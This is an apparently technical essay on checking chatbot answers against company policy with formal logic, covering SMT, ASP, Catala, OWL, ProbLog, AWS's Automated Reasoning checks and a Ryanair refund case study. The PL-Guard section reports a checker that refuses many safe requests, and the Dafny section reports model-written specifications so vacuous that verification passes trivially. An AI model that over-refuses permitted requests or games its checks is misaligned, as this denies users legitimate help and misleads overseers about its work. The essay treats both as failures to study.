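Before the handbook mentioned probation, "yes" was a valid answer for the employee with 18 months' service. With that exception added, an SMT solver can't approve the answer until somebody states that the employee isn't on probation. In an open world, every exception requires an extra fact like this. A closed world treats unstated facts as false, so it assumes that no exception applies, but it also rejects a "yes" for somebody who forgot to mention working full time.

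An "if" rule is right when the handbook describes one route to eligibility and there may be others. If local law gives some newer employees leave, or a manager can waive the 12 months, the chatbot has no basis for a flat "no" and the undetermined verdict is correct. "If and only if" is right when the text contains "only" or the rule set covers every route, but it makes the rules harder to change later. If the company decides that staff from a merged firm are eligible immediately and somebody adds this as a separate SMT rule, a transferred employee with three months' service causes a contradiction. The new route has to go inside the existing formula, whereas in the logic program it can be added as a separate line.

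A closed-world assumption is right when the facts come from a complete record. If an employee isn't on the personnel department's list of probationers, for example, they aren't on probation. A chat message is rarely a complete record of someone's employment. For most company chatbots, it therefore makes sense to treat a benefit as unavailable unless a rule grants it, but to leave unmentioned facts unknown, as the "if and only if" rule does.

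### Writing exceptions so that people can check them

In classical logic, which SMT and OWL both use, adding a rule never removes a conclusion. Because of this property, called monotonicity, adding an exception to an SMT rule set also requires changing the general rule. In the logic program, a new exclusion for suspended employees takes one line, `excluded(X) :- suspended(X)`, and the general rule stays the same.

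Writers can get some of this convenience in classical logic by naming the exceptions. *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, Legalese's guide to a language for legal rules called L4, gives the example of a driving licence whose holder may drive unless it is suspended, but a suspension has no effect if a court has stayed it. One formula can express this by requiring that the person holds a licence and that either there is no suspension or a court has stayed it. But no part of that formula corresponds to the clause about suspension, so a lawyer can't check it clause by clause. L4 writers instead define "suspension is operative" separately and use it as the exception to the general rule. The same technique works in SMT. L4's "unless" is still classical, though, so the software won't determine which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

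Language models encode rules with exceptions much more accurately in ASP than in SMT. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models translate reasoning problems into either ASP or SMT and revise their programs after receiving the solver's output. On problems with default rules and exceptions, the ASP versions were right 92.9% of the time and the SMT versions 35.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The SMT versions answered "unknown" on 94.5% of these problems, although that was the right answer for only a third. On grid puzzles, which have no exceptions, SMT was more accurate, scoring 84.0% against 75.2% for ASP on one set and 72.2% against 56.2% on a harder one. Ishay and Lee attribute this to the models' training data containing more SMT code.

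The large gap on exceptions is weaker evidence against SMT than it seems, because the models had no guidance on how to express a default, and a person can usually get the same effect with "if and only if" rules and explicit values for the missing facts. The gap is still a good reason to closely review any exceptions a model drafts in SMT.

In ASP, two defaults can block each other. Suppose employees on secondment follow the host company's leave policy unless they follow their own employer's, and permanent staff follow their own employer's unless they follow the host's. For a permanent employee on secondment, the program has two solutions, one for each policy. Ishay and Lee's test distinguishes conclusions that hold in every solution from those that hold in at least one. A validator should normally approve only conclusions that hold in every solution, since otherwise it could approve contradictory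 answers to the same question.

Defeasible logic programming also weighs the competing arguments. Its strict rules always hold, while its defeasible rules hold unless a stronger argument defeats them. Galitsky used it in *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* to check GPT-5's answers for errors. On three sets of 1,000 questions and answers, half with inserted inconsistencies, the checker raised F1 (a combination of precision and recall) from 0.49–0.61 for GPT-5 alone to 0.68–0.77. Inserted inconsistencies are probably easier to find than a model's own mistakes. The system also makes a rule strict if it comes from the main part of a sentence and defeasible if it comes from a supporting part. This would be risky for company policies, where a subordinate clause such as "unless the employee is on probation" is binding.

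### Catala, a language for statutes

Legislators tend to write the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes after many paragraphs. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude the gain from their income. The next subsection caps the exclusion at $250,000, then raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, then cancels the exclusion for anyone who used it in the previous two years. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) describe Catala, a programming language that follows this order, so that a lawyer and a programmer can translate a statute one paragraph at a time and keep each paragraph of law beside its code.

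Each value in a Catala program can have a general definition and any number of exceptions, each with its own condition. When the program runs, it finds every definition whose condition is true. If only one applies, the program uses it, and if several apply, it uses the one that is an exception to all the others. The program stops with an error if no definition applies, or if several apply and none is an exception to all the others. True-or-false conditions are false unless a rule makes them true, as Merigoux and colleagues believe the law treats them. Amounts of money and other values have no default.

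Catala's error for conflicting definitions can expose a gap in the law itself. The tutorial chapter *Conditional definitions and exceptions* uses an invented tax of 20%, reduced to 15% for people with two or more children and to 0% for people earning $10,000 or less. A parent of three who earns $9,000 qualifies for both reductions, so the program stops and shows the two conflicting articles. Somebody then has to decide which takes priority. The tutorial gives priority to the 0% rate, because that article comes later and favours the taxpayer, and notes that this is a legal decision.

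Exceptions can also produce wrong answers without causing an error. In the same tutorial, people earning over $100,000 pay 30%, reduced to 25% in overseas territories. An exception in Catala doesn't inherit the conditions of the rule it modifies. If the programmer doesn't repeat the income condition, a childless person overseas who earns $50,000 will pay 25% instead of 20%.

Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while translating the law into Catala. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for improving legal AI with formally verified law, suggests treating Catala's three outcomes as legal findings, with a value as a conclusion, a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute, and an empty result as a gap. It also cites an experiment by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of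 the code was syntactically valid, though not necessarily correct.

Catala is less convenient for checking a chatbot's answers. A Catala program runs on one complete set of facts and, in the 2021 design, stops if it needs a value that nobody has supplied. An SMT solver can consider every possible value of a missing fact at once. A validator built on Catala would have to run the program for each possible value, or ask the user for the fact first. The compiler is also still unstable and lacks some features, according to the project's software page, OCaml's *package catala*.

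### Arithmetic and dates

SMT solvers handle sums and thresholds well, while OWL handles them badly. An OWL class can require more than 12 months' service, because this rule compares one value with a fixed number, but standard OWL can't add someone's wages to their unemployment benefit and compare the total with a limit.

Combining the two is one way round this. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) checks the letters that explain decisions about CalFresh, California's food benefit. An ontology (a formal vocabulary of categories and relations, like the OWL example above) supplies the terms, and an SMT solver checks the rules. In one case, a single person had $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total of $2,678.41 was over the limit of $2,082, so the letter's explanation was consistent with ending CalFresh.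 When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation responsible.

They did the same with 50 cases, and the solver distinguished original decisions from reversed ones about 98% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the right regulation, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income rules to 0.83 for citizenship. Reversing a decision creates about the most obvious contradiction possible, so the 98% doesn't show how well the system would detect a subtly wrong explanation.

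Dates cause trouble in every formalism. AWS's variables can be true-or-false values, whole numbers, decimals or items from a fixed list, but not dates. A writer has to turn a start date into a number such as *tenureMonths*, which AWS suggests describing as a count of *complete* months. For an employee who has worked for 12 months and three weeks, *tenureMonths* is 12, so the condition `(> tenureMonths 12)` is false even though the employee has more than 12 months' service. With an "if and only if" rule, the validator would reject a correct "yes". AWS advises against making the translator calculate values. It is safer to have ordinary code calculate length of service in days from the personnel record.

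Even ordinary programs can give different results for the same date calculation. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) added two years to 29 February 2004 with two common tools. Java's date library gave 28 February 2006, and the Coreutils date program gave 1 March. Section 121 gives some widowed people the $500,000 cap if they sell the home within two years of the death. If the death was on that leap day and the sale was on 1 March 2006, the choice of software could change the cap by $250,000.

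The right convention depends on which rules apply. French civil procedure rounds such deadlines down, while some European rules count every month as 30 days. Monat and colleagues therefore let the programmer choose between rounding up, rounding down and stopping with an error. They also built an analyser that searches a program for results that depend on the rounding, and it found several in a Catala version of French housing benefits. A company can avoid most of these problems by writing its deadlines in days.

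### What slows or defeats a solver

SMT solvers work best with linear arithmetic, which covers adding unknown values, comparing them and multiplying them by fixed numbers. Multiplying two unknowns is much harder. No method can settle every such problem for whole numbers, as Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970. A general method exists for real numbers, but it can be too slow to be practical. Compound interest is harder still when the number of years is unknown, because the unknown is then an exponent.

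Many rules that look non-linear become linear in practice because the premises fix some of the values. For example, "price times quantity" is linear once the customer has said "three tickets". AWS's service returns a "too complex" result when it can't process an input, and AWS recommends using fewer variables and avoiding exponents and irrational numbers. If a rule needs a compound-interest figure, ordinary code can calculate it first and pass the result to the solver as a premise.

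An ASP solver usually starts by replacing variables such as X and M with every relevant value, so a rule that relates several large ranges of numbers can produce too many copies of itself to handle. Prolog can run forever on rules that refer back to themselves. OWL reasoning can take impractically long on large ontologies, and the standard includes restricted versions that are less expressive but faster to reason with.

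### Contradictory rules and consistent answers

Contradictions are dangerous in classical logic because everything follows from them. If the rules and premises can't all be true, a solver will "prove" both that the employee is eligible and that the employee isn't. A validator must therefore check that the rules and premises are consistent before it tests the claim. AWS warns that writing `eligibleForParentalLeave` as a rule on its own is an easy way to create a contradiction. The rule makes everyone eligible in every situation, so any premise that someone isn't eligible contradicts it. A Prolog program can derive both *eligible* and *ineligible* without warning, because Prolog treats them as unrelated names. ASP also allows this unless the writer adds a constraint that forbids it.

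Some systems check only whether an answer is consistent with the rules, which is a much weaker test than entailment. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built one for statements about engine failures. A small classifier turns a sentence from the language model into a logical statement, and the system adds it to an OWL ontology. HermiT, an OWL reasoner, then checks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the system sends an explanation back to the language model for another attempt. Otherwise, the system treats the answer as validated.

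The evidence consists of four sentences. HermiT flagged "Battery causes failure of oil engine" and "Battery does not cause failure of electric engine" and passed two correct statements about pistons and motors. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti simulated the language model's corrected answers by hand and did not report error rates.

In an open world, a false statement passes this test unless some rule excludes it. The ontology's published examples include the rule that a battery causes failure in *some* electric engine. That rule allows a battery to cause failure in an oil engine too, so the prototype must contain a stronger rule for HermiT to have flagged the first sentence. With the "if" version of the parental-leave rule, a consistency check would approve both "you are eligible" and "you are not eligible" for an employee with six months' service. An entailment test, which uses the claim's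 negation, would approve neither.

### When the facts are uncertain

All the formalisms so far need definite facts, which suits a rule about length of service better than one about whether a request is harmful. ProbLog is a version of Prolog in which facts and rules can have probabilities. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether a chatbot has helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and assigns probabilities only to facts.

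For each fact, PL-Guard prompts a language model to judge whether a description of the request or the reply is true. It takes the model's probability for the word "True" and divides it by the sum of the probabilities for "True" and "False". ProbLog then applies the rules to the results. In one case, a user asked how to blow up a balloon, and the model gave a probability of 0.867 that the chatbot had refused and 0.621 that the context was harmless. A rule defines a wrongful refusal as a refusal in a harmless context, and ProbLog calculated its probability as 0.539, roughly the product of the two. Since this was above the threshold of 0.5, PL-Guard instructed the chatbot to answer.

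Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The same 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, wrote the answers, judged them and estimated the facts, and a separate model rated the final answers:

| Method | Safe requests refused or limited | Unsafe requests helped | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 |
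| LLM judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 |

PL-Guard let through one unsafe answer where the judge let through 12, but it refused or limited 36 safe requests, compared with the judge's 13. Chatterji and colleagues didn't test a stricter judge, so the improvement may come from greater caution rather than from the logic. The logic does fairly little in this system. It mostly multiplies pairs of numbers, because the published rules for individual violations each combine two facts and PL-Guard acts on the most probable violation. More detailed rules brought a slight improvement. The system helped with 2.0% of unsafe requests when it used 4 facts instead of 16, and going from 16 to 24 made no difference.

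The probabilities are a weakness because nobody has checked that they are calibrated, meaning that facts given a probability of 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. Multiplying them also treats the facts as independent, although one model estimates them all from the same text. Two facts at 0.7 each give 0.49, which is below the threshold, even if they are nearly always true together. In one failure, a user asked how to get another person's official record. The model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.06, and no rule could correct that. The printed trace at least shows where the error occurred, which is harder to see in a judge's one-word verdict.

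For the parental-leave rule, a probability would be worse than a true-or-false value, because the company can look up whether somebody is on probation. ProbLog is better suited to judgement calls that other formalisms can only represent as true or false, provided that somebody calibrates the probabilities first.

### Matching the formalism to the rule

The language that people review and the language that the solver reads don't have to be the same. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) argues for choosing whichever language a model translates into most reliably and converting the result for the solver. That may be a general programming language. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025), models did better writing ordinary Python than SMT code in 15 of 24 combinations of model and test. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving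 LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which a model chooses a logic for each new problem. A company with a standing rule set chooses once, so it can base the choice on its rules:

| Type of rule | Suitable formalism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, sums and fixed conditions, such as leave, refunds and loan limits | SMT, with "if and only if" where the text covers every route | Each exception adds a fact that somebody must supply |
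| Many exceptions, applied to complete records | ASP or Prolog | A missing fact counts as false |
| Statutes with exceptions to exceptions | Catala | It needs every relevant fact, and the compiler is unstable |
| Categories and relations, such as product types or job grades | OWL | An answer can be consistent with the rules without following from them |
| Categories combined with amounts | An ontology for the vocabulary and SMT for the rules | People have to keep the two in step |
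| Judgement calls, such as whether a request is harmful | ProbLog, or a human reviewer | The probabilities may be badly calibrated |
| Calendar calculations and compound interest | Ordinary code that passes its result to the solver | Rounding conventions differ |

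## Turning a policy document into tested rules

Once a company has chosen a formalism, someone has to extract the rules from its handbook. People can write them by hand, one paragraph at a time, as Catala's users do. Amazon's service instead uses a language model to write a first draft and gives people tools to correct it. In their paper on ARc, Bayless and colleagues call this part of the service the Policy Model Creator. It runs before any customer asks a question, so a company can spend hours on the result.

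### Drafting the rules

The Policy Model Creator first splits the document into passages, because language models reason less well over long texts full of irrelevant material. A language model then extracts the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. It is given the variables it has already declared for that passage, which makes it less likely to create two variables for the same thing. If a rule is malformed, for example because a bracket is missing, the model receives the faulty line and the reason it failed, then tries again. Like Logic-LM's retries, this corrects a rule's form but not its meaning.

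The Creator then combines the passages, which may have produced different variables for the same thing. For example, the passage on parental leave may have produced *tenureMonths*, and the passage on sick pay *monthsOfService*. If both remain, the translator may record an employee's service in one while the relevant rule uses the other, and the solver can't connect them. To find duplicates, the Creator computes an embedding for each variable, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Creator merges variables that cluster together and gives different names to those that share a name but aren't in the same cluster. It then updates the rules to match and drops exact duplicates.

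But similar descriptions can have different meanings. "Notice that the employee must give" and "notice that the employer must give" would probably have close embeddings, and merging them would apply one side's notice period to the other. Bayless and colleagues don't report how often merging causes this error.

The 274-page document, at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) a page, produced 1,467 rules, 1,968 variables and 600 data types, such as fixed lists of values. That is roughly five rules and seven variables a page, and the numbers rose smoothly as the researchers added pages. These counts don't measure how many of the rules were right. A useful variable such as *isFullTime* should appear in many rules, yet there are more variables than rules, so some variables may be duplicates that the merging step missed. At two minutes a rule, one person would need about 49 hours to read all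 the rules once. AWS recommends limiting each rule set to one subject, such as leave or loans, which at least lets the people who know each subject divide that work.

### Checking the draft against itself and the document

Some faults can be found without knowing the policy. ARc checks rule sets for them with a linter, similar to the programs that search code for suspicious patterns. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes the linter's quality report, which covers four kinds of fault, including variables that no rule uses. These matter because the translator might choose one of them instead of the correct variable. The report also lists unused values, such as a "personal" leave type that no rule mentions, and groups of rules that have no variables in common. Separate groups are fine for unrelated subjects such as leave and travel expenses, but within one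 subject they often point to a duplicate variable.

The remaining kind, conflicting rules, takes a solver to find. AWS gives this example:

```
(=> isFullTime eligibleForLeave)
(=> (<= tenureMonths 6) (not eligibleForLeave))
```

A full-time employee with three months' service is eligible under one rule and ineligible under the other. The two rules are still consistent if no such employee exists, so a solver that only checks the rule set for consistency will miss the conflict. The linter has to look for two rules whose conditions can both hold but whose conclusions contradict each other.

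AWS suggests merging the pair into `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 6)) eligibleForLeave)`. This removes the conflict, but the merged rule no longer excludes newer employees, so the validator can't reject an answer that says they are eligible for leave. It is safer to add the six-month condition to the first rule and keep the second.

After the linter runs, experts can review the rules in SMT-LIB, while everyone else reads English sentences that ARc builds from fixed templates such as "if … then …". Bayless and colleagues chose templates over a language model to avoid hallucinations. A model paraphrasing an incorrect rule might hide the mistake by writing what the reader expects the rule to say. A reader who finds a mistake can describe it in plain English, and a language model then revises the rule set.

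The fidelity report helps reviewers find clauses in the document that never became rules, which they can't find by reading the rules alone. It breaks the source text into numbered statements and links each rule and variable to the statements that support it. It also scores coverage (how much of the document the rules represent) and accuracy (how faithfully they represent it) from 0 to 1. Coverage should fall if the handbook excludes employees on probation but no rule mentions probation, and accuracy should fall if a rule requires 24 months' service where the handbook requires 12. Each rule also has its own accuracy score, so a reviewer can start with the lowest-scoring rules.

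AWS explains the scores without giving a formula or evidence of how well they predict errors. Each score comes with a written justification, which suggests that a language model produces the scores. Low scores are therefore useful for finding rules to check, but a rule shouldn't be skipped just because its score is high. Even with coverage of 0.95, the rules could omit an important statement, such as the one about probation.

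### Two kinds of test

Even a careful reader can miss how rules interact, so ARc also lets people test them. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends using two methods in order. The customer starts with scenarios that the solver generates. A scenario is a set of values that the rules allow, for example *isFullTime* = true, *tenureMonths* = 3 and *eligibleForParentalLeave* = true. The service first shows the scenarios most likely to be mistakes, and a person decides whether each one should be possible. If not, the person explains why, and the service proposes a change to the rules.

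A scenario consists of variables and values from the start, so no language model has to interpret it. The solver has also proved that the rules allow it. Someone who knows the policy may still object to the scenario. If so, only the rule set can be wrong.

The "if" version of the parental-leave rule allows the scenario with three months' service. A reviewer who rejects that scenario has in effect decided that the handbook means "only if". Scenarios are a good way to get this decision from a personnel manager who would not read a formula.

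The other kind of test pairs a question and answer with the verdict the customer expects. In AWS's example, an employee who has worked full time for two years asks about parental leave, the answer is "Yes, you are eligible for parental leave", and the expected verdict is "valid". This test runs the whole validator. The translator has to turn "2 years" into *tenureMonths* = 24, and the rules then have to entail the claim. If the verdict is wrong, either step may be at fault, so AWS advises checking the translation first. If the translator produced *tenureMonths* = 2, the variable's description needs a sentence about converting years to months, and the rules may be fine.

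Question-and-answer tests can catch omissions that scenarios miss. The solver builds scenarios from the variables in the rule set, so if the draft left out probation, no scenario will include it. A reviewer will see a scenario in which a full-time employee with 18 months' service is eligible, and approve it. Someone who writes questions from the handbook, preferably without having seen the rules, is more likely to ask about probation.

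Tests at the exact threshold are also useful. AWS's documentation describes the leave policy as requiring "12+ months" and "at least 12 months", but its rule uses `(> tenureMonths 12)`. An employee with exactly 12 complete months qualifies under the description but not under the rule. None of the linter's four categories covers this mismatch, since both `>` and `>=` are valid logic.

One of the tools that AWS announced in June 2026 makes some corrections to the rules automatically, using tests that the customer has written. Rules adjusted until they pass a set of tests can end up fitting those tests better than the policy document, so it makes sense to keep some tests back and run them only at the end.

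### An airline's refund rules

Bayless and colleagues tried the whole process on Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated aren't entitled to a refund. Further on, it lists special circumstances in which they are, including when the airline has denied them boarding. The Policy Model Creator turned these passages into two rules:

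```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

In one test question, an airline denied a passenger boarding and the flight operated without them. The answer, that the passenger could have a refund, was correct. But these facts trigger two rules, one making the passenger ineligible and the other eligible. ARc returned "impossible", its label for premises that contradict the rules, along with the two rules.

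The mistake is an easy one for a system that reads a document in pieces, and Bayless and colleagues saw it repeatedly. The passage with the general rule looks complete by itself. To repair it, somebody has to add the exception to the general rule's conditions:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate
         (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
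```

Each of the other special circumstances needs the same treatment.

An "impossible" verdict is the better outcome here because it reveals the conflict. Suppose the passenger writes that the plane left without them but doesn't say why. Under the original rules, the solver can prove that they get no refund, because the rules are consistent only if the airline didn't deny them boarding. The validator would then approve a wrong "no". After the repair, the answer is undetermined, and the chatbot can ask what happened. The rules may therefore still conflict even if no test returns "impossible".

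### What the vetting achieved

Bayless and colleagues measured the effect of human revision by running 62 tests on both the Creator's unedited draft of the Ryanair rules and a version that a person had revised. Roughly a third of the tests came from the policy's own sentences, a third from a language model, and a third from three people who wrote their own questions and answers. The researchers decided by hand which answers were right.

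| | Unedited draft | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, out of 44 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

The revision took several person-hours. The verdicts helped to identify what needed fixing. An ambiguous or untranslatable answer usually meant that a variable was missing or badly described, and a verdict of "impossible" pointed to inconsistent rules.

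The revised system approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but the drop from two false approvals to none could easily be luck. If the system approved a fraction *r* of wrong answers, the chance of seeing none in 18 would be (1 − *r*)^18, which is still 5% when *r* is about 0.15. The true rate could therefore be as high as 15% at the usual 95% confidence level. The person revising the rules had also run some of the tests along the way, and only about a third were held out. If wrong answers were spread evenly, about six were in the held-out third, and seeing no false approvals in six is compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

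The improvement in recall is larger and more believable, although Bayless and colleagues don't give separate held-out test results for recall either. Even so, the vetted system failed to approve 24 of 44 correct answers, so a company can't count on a few hours of editing to produce a validator that approves most correct answers.

### Translating the rules back into English

If one refund policy takes several hours, a 274-page manual could take weeks, so it would help to know which rules most need a person's attention. A common approach is the round trip, in which a language model translates a rule into logic and back, and a person or program checks whether the meaning has changed.

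Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add one more translation so that a solver can do the comparison. A language model translates a legal rule into logic. A second call to the model, given only the logic, translates it into English, and a third, given only that English, translates it back into logic. All three calls use the same fixed vocabulary. An SMT solver then searches for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent.

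They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules (hunting and fishing) from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, the formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the set. When they differed, a model judged which translation had first lost the meaning, and that step and all later ones were redone, up to three times. This raised agreement to between 79% and 86% when each model judged its own work. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude judged, agreement reached 90.7% on traffic rules and 94.7% on wildlife rules. GPT-5.2 was a poor judge of its own translations, largely because it was prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. It identified the first step as the faulty one in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses.

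These increases may overstate how much the rules themselves improved. On the traffic rules, about three-quarters of Claude's repairs changed the English version or the second formula, which are part of the check, and left the original rule as it was.

Passing the check is some evidence that a rule is accurate. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's rules without seeing the solver's result. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. In this small sample, most failures were false alarms, but failed rules were still more likely than passing ones to contain an error. A separate language model compared the original law with the English version and classed about 16% of the passing rules as contradictory or unrelated, compared with 29% of the failing ones. That model has known weaknesses on legal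 text, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

A rule can pass and still be wrong because only the first translation is made from the original text. Suppose the model drops the full-time condition and writes a rule that everyone with more than 12 months' service is eligible for leave. The English version will describe that rule accurately, so the solver will find the second formula equivalent to the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also found 26 rules that no repair method could bring into agreement, and exceptions were a recurring cause. The model would restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation would then encode the opposite of the law. Given what happened with Ryanair's policy, a person should probably read every rule with an exception, regardless of its score.

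Comparing the English version with the original text avoids the blind spot, at least in principle. Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTrans*, do this by measuring how many words the two texts share, with more weight for rarer words. They used 2,100 logic puzzles that came with reference formulas. The higher the overlap, the more often the translation was equivalent to the reference:

| Word overlap | Puzzles | Equivalent to the reference |
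|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80% to 90% | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70% to 80% | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70% | 552 | 54.1% |

Yet accuracy didn't improve when Liu and colleagues kept only translations with at least 75% overlap. This left 67.7% of the puzzles, and the system was right on 94.2% of them, compared with 94.46% of all the puzzles. The reason seems to be that "right" here means correctly reporting whether a puzzle has a solution, which is possible even with a wrong formula. Based on the table, only about 84% of the translations were equivalent to the reference, so at least one puzzle in ten got the right result from a wrong formula. Equivalence is the better guide for a rule set, which has to give the right verdict on many different questions.

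Word overlap is a crude measure for policies. "Employees on probation are eligible" and "employees on probation are not eligible" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Word overlap is most useful for ordering rules for review, with the lowest scores first.

### Rules that constrain nothing

A rule can also pass every check so far and still have no effect. This problem is called vacuity. *Bounded Loops* traces the term to research on checking hardware and software designs, where Beer and colleagues described in 2001 how a design can pass a check for the wrong reason. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the standard example. A system in which nobody ever sends a request meets the requirement that every request eventually receives a grant.

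The clearest measurements come from program code, not company policies. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers can state requirements on a function's result and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. They used an earlier system's prompt, whose example stated no such requirement. On a standard set of 164 programming problems, with ten attempts each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% stated no requirement on the result, so the verifier could check only other properties, such as that the program finishes. Only 1.9% stated a requirement that referred to a named specification.

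Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference to a named specification doesn't prove a requirement is vacuous, since a meaningful requirement can be written directly into the function. A specification can also be referenced and still be too weak. In one of their illustrations, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is at least zero. A function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their own system requires a reference to a named specification, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of problems. Weak specifications are one possible cause, as are faults in the translation to the final language or in the tests.

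Written access policies can also contain clauses that never apply. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses that restrict who may do what in a computer system and found that 12 applied to no request. All 12 had passed a soundness check, because a clause that covers nothing can't wrongly block anything. One restricted "registered private receivers" in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. The researchers also deliberately wrote clauses using the policy's everyday names instead of the system's own, and all six resulting clauses applied to no request.

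The harm from an empty rule depends on how the validator approves answers. One that approves any answer consistent with its rules will approve everything if the rules constrain nothing. ARc approves only what the rules entail, so the same rule set would leave most answers undetermined. But ARc can still approve a wrong answer when an exclusion is empty. Suppose the general leave rule doesn't mention probation, and a separate exclusion uses a duplicate variable, *isProbationer*, while the translator records probation in *onProbation*. The exclusion never applies, so ARc labels a "yes" answer "valid" for an employee on probation with 18 months' service.

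A company can look for such rules by trying to break them:

- Ask the solver for a situation in which all the rules are true and this rule's "if" part is also true. If there isn't one, the rule can never apply.
- Delete the rule and ask whether the remaining rules entail it. If they do, it adds nothing.
- Delete the rule and rerun the saved tests. If every verdict stays the same, either the rule has no effect in practice or nobody has tested it. This can catch the *isProbationer* mistake, which the two solver checks miss.
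- Change a detail, such as `>` to `>=`, and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, ask the solver for a situation in which the old and new rules differ.

For the parental-leave rule, the last check produces the missing test case, an employee with exactly 12 months' service. Programmers call this mutation testing. A rule that never applies to real questions may still be correct, because some circumstances are rare, so it needs review rather than automatic deletion.

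Rules can also entail too much. If they contradict each other, every statement follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mathematical statement with contradictory assumptions whose translation back into English still passed as faithful. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. The equivalent for a policy is to add a new variable that no rule mentions and check whether the rules and a test's premises entail it. If they do, they contain a contradiction.

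### Who settles what the policy means

Some of the problems in the Ryanair study came from the policy itself, not its translation into rules. The policy covers a death before the day of travel but leaves open what happens if someone dies on the day. It also offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. A solver can't resolve these ambiguities, and the engineer editing the rules shouldn't be the one to decide them.

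The decision should be made by whoever would answer for it if a customer complained, which for refunds probably means the head of customer relations together with a lawyer. EU law on air passengers' rights also has a five-hour threshold for refunds, so the airline can't just choose the cheaper reading. Whoever decides should record the decision and the reason for it, and ideally correct the published policy too, so that the validator doesn't enforce a reading that customers can't find anywhere.

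According to AWS, ARc's "Resolve ambiguities" command rewrites the descriptions of variables and types so that the translators disagree less often. Clarifying *tenureMonths* is a technical job, but a new description that counts contractors' months as service changes who gets leave. The person who clicks "Accept changes" may not have the authority to decide that.

### When the policy changes

Someone also needs to be responsible for updating the rules after launch. If the personnel department shortens the qualifying period from 12 months to six and nobody updates the rules, the validator will stop approving some correct answers. If the department instead lengthens the period to 18 months, the validator will approve some wrong answers and attach a proof to each.

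AWS keeps an editable draft of the rules and numbered versions that nobody can change. A chatbot's guardrail can point to either, but using a numbered version keeps half-finished edits from affecting the chatbot's users. Each verdict based on particular rules lists those rules and the version they came from, so the company can later establish why it approved an answer. Companies can also save tests and rerun them after every edit.

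Some of those tests should fail after the policy changes. When the qualifying period falls to six months, a test that expects "invalid" for an employee with eight months' service is out of date, and somebody has to correct the test, not the rule. A solver can list situations in which the old and new versions of the rules give different results. The policy's owner can then check that these differences are intended. An unexpected difference, such as a change for part-time staff, probably means that the edit affected more than it should have.

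The new version doesn't always replace the old one for everybody. If an airline changes its refund terms in June, the old terms may still apply to a ticket bought in May. The company can either keep both versions running and choose between them by purchase date, or add a variable to the new rules for when the ticket was bought, such as "before June". Separate versions are easier to check, but the software has to know the purchase date before it can choose one.

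## Translating an answer into claims the validator can check

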